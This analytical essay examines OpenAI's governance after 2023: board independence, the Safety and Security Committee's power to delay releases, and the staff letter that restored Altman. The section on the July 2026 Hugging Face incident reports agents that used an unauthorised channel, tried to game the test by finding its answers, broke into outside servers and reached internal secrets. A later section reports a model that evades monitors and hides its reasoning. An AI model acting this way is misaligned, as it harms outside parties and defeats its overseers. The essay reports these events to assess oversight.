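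Taylor and Summers had a reason to prefer a result that let Altman stay. They owed their seats to the deal that brought him back, and a finding that he had to go would have restarted the crisis they had come in to end. The result was more mixed than one might expect from a whitewash, since it upheld the old board's right to dismiss him. But the new board chose to publish so little of the evidence that outsiders had to take the rest on trust.

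### Paul Christiano and the second Foundation-only seat

At the start of September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, and the state agreements' deadline for a second was less than two months away. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the Group's board as a non-voting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director, but the Foundation's announcement contradicts this.

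Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that does that testing, and has promised to stay out of all its model evaluations and any other work there that concerns OpenAI.

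Christiano wrote in a social media post about joining the board that rapid progress in AI carried a significant near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it rose to the occasion.

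Whether Christiano's appointment met OpenAI's obligation depends on whether one uses Delaware's wording or California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that minimum exactly. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General instead requires that, within a year, at least one "current" director besides the chair serve only on the Foundation's board.

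"Current" could mean someone who was a director when the parties signed in October 2025. In that case Christiano, who was not a director then, would not count, and one of the people on both boards had to give up a seat at the Group. None of them has. OpenAI seems to have understood the duty this way, because it wrote on its website that a second Foundation director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which implies a director who already served on the Group's board.

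The word could also refer to whoever is a director when the deadline arrives, in which case Christiano counts. This reading fits the purpose better, though perhaps not the grammar, since California presumably wanted a second person without duties to the Group's shareholders and had little reason to care when that person joined. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site highly critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it calls the timing a public relations move after a summer of safety incidents. OpenAI most likely kept its promise without the Group's board having to give anything up.

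Adding Christiano, rather than having a director such as Seligman give up her seat at the Group, does make some difference. Nine of the Foundation's directors still owe duties to the Group as well, and her leaving the Group's board would have reduced that to eight. But Christiano brings a new vote and a new point of view, which moving an existing director would not have done.

Christiano's access to information is less secure than Kolter's. The California memorandum entitles Kolter, as the committee's chair, to attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and to receive everything the directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. It grants no such rights to a second Foundation-only director. Christiano's place as an observer rests on OpenAI's own announcements.

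### How independent the directors are

All nine of the Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, which has eleven members. When OpenAI restructured, the extent of the overlap was unknown, and an outside expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) called it a big question. The two appointments of July 2026 increased the overlap.

Some of those people also do business with OpenAI. The coalition's list includes five of the Group's eight nonemployee directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20bn contract with OpenAI about two months after the state agreements. By the same site's count, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2bn in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI.

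These ties vary in strength. BNY and Nubank buy OpenAI's products, and OpenAI profiles both on its website, but a bank can buy models from another supplier and would be little affected by a change of chief executive at OpenAI. Sierra and Quora sell products that run on OpenAI's models, so they have more to lose from a dispute with it. Ogunlesi's data-centre fund depends on AI companies continuing to build, and OpenAI is one of the biggest builders. If he helped dismiss Altman, the greater risk for him would be that OpenAI's expansion might stall, rather than that Altman might retaliate.

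D'Angelo's business with OpenAI did not stop him from voting to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Quora had already launched Poe. It could even have given him a motive to act against Altman, since OpenAI was starting to compete with Poe. A director's commercial ties make his motives harder to judge, but they don't show which way he will vote.

Taylor's tie probably matters most because he chairs both boards. A chair normally sets the agenda and leads any discussion about the chief executive held without him. A director with doubts about Altman would naturally go to Taylor first. If Taylor then organised a dismissal that failed, as the last one did, his own company would depend on a supplier run by the man he had tried to remove.

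Under the California memorandum, a majority of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". The Group's board itself decides whether a director meets that description. OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent, which makes eight of the Group's nine. If the five with ties on the coalition's list were not counted as independent, only three would remain, two short of a majority.

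The New York Stock Exchange would apply a firmer test. Under its listing rules, a director is not independent if he works for a business that, in any of the past three years, paid the listed company or received from it more than $1m or 2% of the business's own revenue, whichever is greater. BNY has revenue of roughly $20bn a year, so it would have to pay OpenAI more than about $400m in a year to disqualify Vince. Sierra and Quora are far smaller and depend on AI models, so Taylor or D'Angelo could plausibly fail the test.

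The exchange, though, does not require an independent majority at companies where one holder has most of the votes for directors. The Foundation is probably such a holder, since it alone appoints the Group's directors. Even after a listing, then, the requirement might come only from the state agreements, and the Group's board would judge whether it is met.

OpenAI also promised the attorneys general that only independent directors would sit on the Group's committees on audit and risk, on pay, and on nominations and governance. These committees would normally review a chief executive's dealings with his own investments, set his pay and look for his successor. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees exist or of who sits on them.

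The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in early September. The new staff work on grants and general operations. The best known is Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the Foundation's funding for AI resilience and whose name is among the first on the 2023 staff letter. The Group's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the directors' annual training.

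The Foundation could change this without Altman's consent. The Group must supply, free of charge, whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Its directors could therefore ask at any time for a chief executive's office and a few analysts to follow the Group's work, though there is no sign that they have. Part-time directors who wanted to challenge Altman would probably find such a staff more useful than another board seat.

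### What the board is known to have refused him

The board's clearest refusals concern safety. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be postponed, that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that it had met no pushback. The committee is part of the Foundation's board, so these count as board actions, though only part of the board took them.

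Outside safety, there is little record of the board using its power. The largest change of plan came in May 2025, when OpenAI gave up its proposal to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI presented this as the board's decision, made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI changed course "after engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Some directors may have wanted the change anyway, but they had been considering the original plan for months, and the main thing that changed in that time was the outside pressure.

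Altman's pay is a more ambiguous case. In 2024 Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed giving him shares in OpenAI. He reportedly received none in the restructuring (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). Directors may have refused, or Altman may have decided that the shares were not worth the criticism.

Other important votes went the way Altman wanted. In February 2025, after he had publicly dismissed a $97.4bn bid for the nonprofit's assets from a group led by Elon Musk, the directors unanimously rejected it. They also unanimously approved the terms of the restructuring.

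Critics conclude from this that the board follows Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier, and Kolter's testimony later showed that its committee had held up releases. Transformer's view that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman" is closer to the public record, though Transformer gives no example.

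The public record shows little of what happens in the boardroom. OpenAI publishes no minutes or votes, and as a private company it files few of the reports that a listed one must. Even the two formal delays became widely known only because Musk sued and Kolter had to testify. Directors also rarely vote down a chief executive they intend to keep. If they dislike a plan, they tell him beforehand and he withdraws or changes it, so the board could often restrain Altman without anyone outside knowing.

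The trial makes it harder to assume that this has been happening. Musk's claim gave OpenAI a strong incentive to show the nonprofit standing up to management, and Kolter's delays were good evidence of that. If the directors had also blocked a major deal or reversed a commercial decision for the sake of the mission, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have wanted the jury to hear about it, unless the details were too sensitive. This is only an inference from silence, but it suggests that the directors have rarely refused management anything serious outside safety.

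OpenAI can reasonably reply that a low number of refusals is not necessarily a fault. The 2023 board was willing to overrule its chief executive and nearly lost the company. Since then the board has recruited much more experienced directors, kept one of the people who dismissed Altman as a voting member, and made sure that Altman is the only employee on the board. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit remains in control. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". That claim is hard to dismiss because Christiano had publicly doubted OpenAI's course.

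The defence is strongest on safety, where both directors without seats at the Group work and where the board has demonstrably acted. It is weaker on business decisions and on Altman's own conduct, which led the old board to dismiss him. Most of the directors who would have to act on those matters also owe duties to the company's shareholders, and five of them have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. There is no publicly known case of them saying no on either subject.

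The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due in autumn 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to describe occasions when directors' duties to the Foundation and the Group had conflicted, and what the directors decided. The paper also asked OpenAI to include the names of the directors it counts as independent, the standard it applies, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

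## The committee that can stop a model release

The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court came from the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation board committee that he chairs. It is the only body at OpenAI outside management with an explicit power to hold back a particular model. Delaying a release is far less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive, because the company keeps its leader and staff and loses only time. The committee can therefore act with little risk of a revolt like the one in 2023, provided it learns of a danger soon enough.

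OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 as an advisory body and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. Altman led it with Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to OpenAI (2024). One recommendation was to make the committee independent. In September 2024 Altman left, Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. A year later, Kolter said the state agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025).

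### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI judges its models under its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and last updated in April 2025. The current version covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research. Each has two danger levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

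A release decision then goes through three steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the model and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision. It can ask for more information, require further safeguards or halt the release.

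Altman can overrule the advisory group, so only the third step is outside his control. California's agreement with OpenAI lets the committee halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Altman therefore cannot defeat an objection by showing that the model passed its tests, and the committee does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. The California Attorney General also had OpenAI agree to a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.

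The committee gets its authority from the Foundation's board, which could narrow that authority. The Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before a material change, but the agreement does not require his consent. Altman has one of the board's eleven votes, so he would need five other directors to agree to a change. They would probably refuse in ordinary times. But in a long dispute over an expensive launch, the committee would need to keep the support of a board on which most directors also serve the Group.

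The committee's power before a release is less clear. Its mandate covers "model development and deployment", and it may require "mitigation measures". The most drastic measure the agreement mentions is halting a release. Pausing training probably also counts as a mitigation measure, because the mandate includes development, but the wording could be read the other way.

The gap matters more as OpenAI uses its models for its own research. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites the company's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. A model doing this work inside OpenAI could be dangerous even if OpenAI never released it.

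The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the new one "watered-down", partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI offers to outsiders. California can fine the company for breaking the new, weaker framework but not the older one. For models that stay inside OpenAI, the committee is often the only body outside management that could object.

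### Why money may not count

On safety and security, the Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, lifting their usual duty to weigh shareholders' interests. The same rule covers the committee's decisions. OpenAI could adopt this unusual provision because Delaware's corporation law lets a charter change how directors use their powers.

If delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, the committee would have to ignore that loss and ask only whether an earlier or a later release served humanity better. This rule also protects members who vote for delay, because a shareholder could hardly sue them for failing to count money that the charter required them to ignore. The protection is useful to members who sit on both boards and owe duties to shareholders on everything else.

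Financial interests can still influence the decision through arguments about the mission. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it would lose its lead if it delayed a release. The rule allows this argument but excludes arguments about harm to shareholders, even though both may lead to the same vote. The argument about rivals isn't necessarily a bad one, but a director who was really thinking about the share price could use it too, so a violation would be very hard to prove.

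California's summary of the rule mentions the Group's board and the committee, but not officers. The rule therefore binds Altman when he votes as a director, but less clearly when he decides as chief executive whether to accept the advisory group's advice. He answers to directors who have to apply the rule, so the gap matters little for decisions that reach them.

The committee's power also depends heavily on who decides what counts as a safety matter. OpenAI has not published its definition, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. If management treats such a contract as ordinary business, the directors may weigh the revenue and the committee may have no say.

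### Two delays without a fight

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, about 20 months after the committee gained its powers. The committee also caused smaller delays "many other times" by asking for data before its final review. These are probably better evidence of its everyday influence than the two formal delays, because they suggest that the company waits for the committee to finish and that the review comes early enough to affect the release date.

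He did not give the public enough information to judge the two formal delays. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. The lack of pushback could mean that Altman accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked for a few days when the launch date was flexible. There is no publicly known case of the committee halting a release for good, or of Altman pressing for a launch that it refused. The committee has shown that it can delay a release when management cooperates, but it is unclear whether it could stop managers determined to go ahead.

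### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets online, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability internally. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

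About 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 took part in the attack. Most of these were trying to get past the test by finding its answers or working out how OpenAI scored it. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

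The main events, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios and Not For Private Gain give them, were these:

- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the unauthorised channel and found agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop.
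- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- From 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July.

The committee first appears in OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, where the company said that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later, a spokesperson repeated to Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. On 28 July the company said it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has not said what, if anything, the committee knew between late May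 and the day the company connected its agents to the attack.

The committee probably knew very little about the unauthorised channel. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the channel or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. If the news had not reached the people repairing the system, it is unlikely to have reached part-time directors.

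Kolter's right to information would not have helped, because it covers only what reaches the Group's directors and so excludes anything management withholds from them. The agreement gives him no explicit right to incident logs or to a call from the security team.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The coalition does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier failures, and it wants OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that, with hindsight, some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. During these tests, OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security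 team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

There is a reasonable defence for not telling the committee at first. A large laboratory produces so many security alerts that directors who received them all would soon stop reading, and in June staff thought this one was minor. But overseeing models that escape their isolation is close to the centre of the committee's job, and by late June OpenAI had seen this happen more than once. The old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter because nobody had told it. In 2026 the committee could have missed the warnings without anyone hiding them, because those who saw them didn't recognise what they were seeing.

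The mission-only rule did not help either, because on-call staff made the decision of 27 June and, as far as outsiders know, no director had a chance to apply it. The framework's strictest rule did not apply because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The tests were partly meant to find out how capable the models were, so OpenAI had to run a possibly dangerous model with reduced safeguards before it could know whether the strictest rule applied.

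OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In a September training run, a model again reached the internet without permission. This time monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

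That is a large improvement on July in how quickly engineers respond, but OpenAI's account of 26 August does not mention the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules require anyone to inform it. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour, and the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings about the intrusion. As OpenAI described them, neither task included asking what the directors knew.

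### Who paused training and released Astra

OpenAI held back work on its models several times in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its account of the attack.

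On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. A model meets the threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

The framework did not specify the safeguards that a Critical model needs, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out. OpenAI had intended to fill the gap before any model reached that level, and promised again on 18 August to update the framework, but it designated Astra Critical before doing so. The advisory group, Altman and the committee therefore had no detailed standard, agreed in advance, against which to judge Astra. The committee didn't legally need one, since its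 power does not depend on thresholds. In practice, though, part-time directors without a written standard have to rely more on the people presenting the evidence.

OpenAI had good evidence for releasing Astra. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The company also built tests that imitated the July attack by giving models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

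But Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. Missing monitors were one of the main failures in July. OpenAI responds that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and that the company now monitors all outside use in which Astra uses tools.

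Careful people could have disagreed about releasing Astra, so it would be useful to know the committee's view, but neither of OpenAI's September statements mentions it. The committee presumably reviewed the model and let the release go ahead, since OpenAI (2025) had described it as overseeing major model releases and Kolter spoke in court of a "final review". The safety researcher Paul Christiano did not take part as a member, because the Foundation announced his appointment to the committee six days after the launch.

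After the September training incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped October's planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

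The table sets out who took each of these decisions, as far as the public evidence goes.

| Decision | Date | Who took it | Committee's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays of releases | Between September 2024 and May 2026 | The committee asked, and management complied | Requested both |
| Letting the hacking test continue after an alert | 27 June 2026 | OpenAI staff on call | None |
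| Two-week training pause | Announced 18 August 2026 | Management | Briefings on the new security controls |
| Restarting the largest training run | 28 August 2026 | Management | None |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Management | Presumably reviewed it |
| Pause after the September incident | Late September 2026 | Management | None |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September 2026 | Management | None |

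"Management" is an inference in most of these rows. OpenAI says "we" made the decisions, which could include the committee, and does not say whether Altman decided personally. But the company was quick to mention the committee when it wanted to show oversight of the July review, and it would have had a similar reason to say so if the committee had ordered a pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still presents the pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own. It adds only that the advisory group may review such decisions and that the committee may oversee them.

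The committee may have influenced these decisions in private, and management may have acted early because it expected questions from Kolter. Even so, the public evidence mostly shows OpenAI's management restraining itself. That counts in Altman's favour, since delaying a flagship model is expensive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forced him to delay.

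The restart on 28 August would have been a better test of the committee than the pause, because management had a strong incentive to resume its largest run and somebody had to judge whether the new protections were good enough. If the committee's approval right covers training at all, it ought to cover that decision, but OpenAI has not said whether it asked for the committee's approval.

### Part-time members and an unpublished mandate

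Kolter heads a university department, D'Angelo runs Quora, and the committee's other members are also part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has any staff. Peters reports that the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the people who want to launch a model also supply most of the evidence about whether it is safe.

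If the Foundation used its right to ask the Group for staff, the committee could have an analyst with access to test results and incident reports. An analyst might have connected the May observations with the June alert, which nobody inside the company seems to have done in time. The analyst would also give members a second opinion on management's case for a release.

The nonprofit's board set the committee's mandate in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has never published. The contract containing the approval right is not public either, though OpenAI agreed to give California's attorney general a copy. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the committee votes, whether it can stop a training run or what management has to tell it. At present they can verify almost nothing the committee has done beyond what Kolter said under oath. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit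 law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance when it has to disclose so little. Christiano himself wants outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The voting rule could matter because some committee members have closer ties to the business than others. If the members named in 2024 are still serving, Christiano's arrival brings the committee to five. He and Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the Group's. Under Delaware's default rule, a committee acts by a majority of the members present, so if all five attend, Kolter and Christiano would need one of the other three to stop a release. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells access to OpenAI's models, so a delay could keep a new model from Quora's customers.

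Christiano has the technical knowledge that a committee without staff most needs. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it said he had promised to stay out of model evaluations and OpenAI matters. That promise applies only to his government job, so he can take part in every decision at OpenAI.

It does have drawbacks for the committee. Christiano cannot help produce the government's test results, which would be a rare source of evidence that does not come through OpenAI's management. He also has less time for the committee than a full-time member would. But his career outside the company makes it easier for him to vote against a launch that its leaders want.

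## The employee letter and the power of the staff

OpenAI's employees have no vote on who leads the company and no formal right to stop a release. But they often see trouble before the directors do, as when a team noticed the agents' unauthorised channel in May 2026. In November 2023, their threat to leave pushed the board into reinstating Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. WBUR's *OpenAI is a threat to labor* (2023) called the revolt one of the most successful collective actions in the technology industry. Whether the staff could use the same power against Altman depends largely on why they supported him in 2023.

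### What the staff demanded

Early on Monday 20 November 2023, employees began circulating a letter to the board. They demanded that every director resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Greg Brockman get their jobs back. In the closing lines, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signatories warned that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. They said they would do this "imminently" unless the board gave way, though the words "may choose" left each of them free to stay.

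The journalist Kara Swisher posted an early count of 505 signatures on the letter. Later that day, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* (Vance, Ludlow and Savov) put the count at about 600, and by the afternoon it had passed 700, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 of 770 employees by the end of Monday, and *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (Wolfe, 2023) gives 749 the next morning. Early reports put the workforce at between 700 and 770. If there were 770 employees and 749 signatures, 97% of employees had signed and 21 had not.

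It is less clear who organised the letter. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft it, but she named neither the firm nor her source. Senior managers were probably involved too, because the passages in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* describe talks that most employees could not have witnessed. In those talks, the leadership team urged the directors to resign and worked with them "around the clock" on a compromise.

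Two of the signatures, Ilya Sutskever's and Mira Murati's, are hard to explain as support for Altman. Sutskever had voted to dismiss him three days earlier. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever said that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty and had discussed removing him with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He compiled the evidence in a 52-page memo to the outside directors. He said under oath in October 2025 that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

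Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever told the court he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Staff had also been pressing him all weekend to switch. Murati had wanted Altman back from early on, and the staff listed her removal as interim chief executive among their grievances. Sutskever and Murati had done the most to document the case against Altman. Both signed for his return, but neither has withdrawn the substance of that case, so signing did not necessarily mean trusting him.

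### Why nearly everyone signed

Some of the support for Altman was certainly personal. A researcher quoted by The Guardian posted that everyone at OpenAI was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be no company left to govern. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the five days showed most employees preferred a conventional startup to the cautious laboratory OpenAI's founders had described. On that view, employees were loyal to the kind of company Altman had built, and he was the person most likely to keep it that way.

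Sutskever had worked with the employees for years but had not expected them to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He may have misread them, but much of the feeling may also have grown over the weekend in response to how the board behaved.

The letter is good evidence that the staff were angry at the directors. They complained that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission and lacked the competence to oversee the company. In the text that Neowin published, they also accused the directors of saying that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed under oath that Helen Toner had said something to that effect, in a meeting where executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Her remark can be defended as a reading of a nonprofit's duty, since OpenAI existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve itself. Sutskever could imagine extreme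 circumstances in which it would be true, but he was sure that these were not extreme enough. To employees who had heard no reason for the dismissal, it must have sounded as if the board did not care whether they had jobs.

Paul Washington, who ran a research centre on corporate governance, thought the board could perhaps have avoided the letter if employees had known more about who held power at OpenAI and how they used it (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023, *OpenAI’s Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and one of the few who did not sign, supports the same explanation. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should have resigned but objected to details of the letter, including that it did not call for the new board to be independent. That objection is a little unfair, since the staff did ask for two independent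 directors, although they suggested the names themselves and said nothing about the remaining seats.

Aschenbrenner also said that colleagues felt pressure to sign. The names were on a list that everybody could see, so anyone who didn't sign would be easy to identify if Altman came back. Toner described the same fear on *The TED AI Show* in 2024. She said staff heard that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that people were scared to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. That explanation suits Toner, because it attributes the revolt to the problem the board had tried to solve.

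Later events lend it some support. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that, when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, a lawyer asked what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". Many of the others who had not signed had also left by then. They may have left because they disliked the company's direction, rather than because anyone punished them, and OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for sharing a document containing sensitive information. But if his account is accurate, the company was still interested months later in who had not signed.

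### What a collapse would have cost the staff

OpenAI paid its employees partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees could cash these in only when the company arranged a sale. In November 2023 Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86bn and was due to close in early December. The buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

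Suppose an employee held units worth $1m at that price and planned to sell half. If Altman returned, she could expect $500,000 in cash within weeks and would keep units worth another $500,000. If he did not return and her colleagues followed him to Microsoft, all her units might become worthless. If he did not return but everyone else remained at OpenAI, she would still own the units, but she would have no buyer and they would probably be worth less than before.

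Employees had almost nothing to lose by signing the letter. Its wording did not oblige them to leave, and those who did leave would have jobs at Microsoft or elsewhere. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. So even employees with no opinion of Altman had a financial reason to want him back and little reason not to sign.

One difficulty with treating money as the main motive is that Microsoft might have made up the loss. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* speculated that Microsoft would replace the units with its own stock, paid out over several years, and offer packages above $10m to people who had been at OpenAI for a while. Employees who expected this had less financial reason to prefer OpenAI's survival and less to fear from leaving, which made their threat to leave more credible.

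The other difficulty with the financial explanation is that one more signature made little difference once the first 500 had made a collapse believable. The next 250 signatories would have gained from the tender offer whether or not they signed, as long as the others did, so peer pressure explains their signatures better than money does.

Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own stake. He may be telling the truth, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what the stake was worth, and he still has a financial interest in OpenAI that has grown since he left.

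The fear that OpenAI would fall apart fits the evidence best as the reason employees signed. Sutskever gave this reason under oath, and people with quite different motives could share it, such as an engineer who wanted to sell her units and a researcher who thought humanity would be worse off without OpenAI. Each new signature made a collapse more likely, which gave the remaining employees another reason to want the crisis over quickly. By Monday evening, the simplest way to end it was to bring Altman back.

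Nobody knows how many employees would have left. The Irish Times cites someone close to the negotiations who said the directors were prepared to find out. The directors gave in the next day, so the threat worked without anyone carrying it out.

### Whether the staff could turn against Altman

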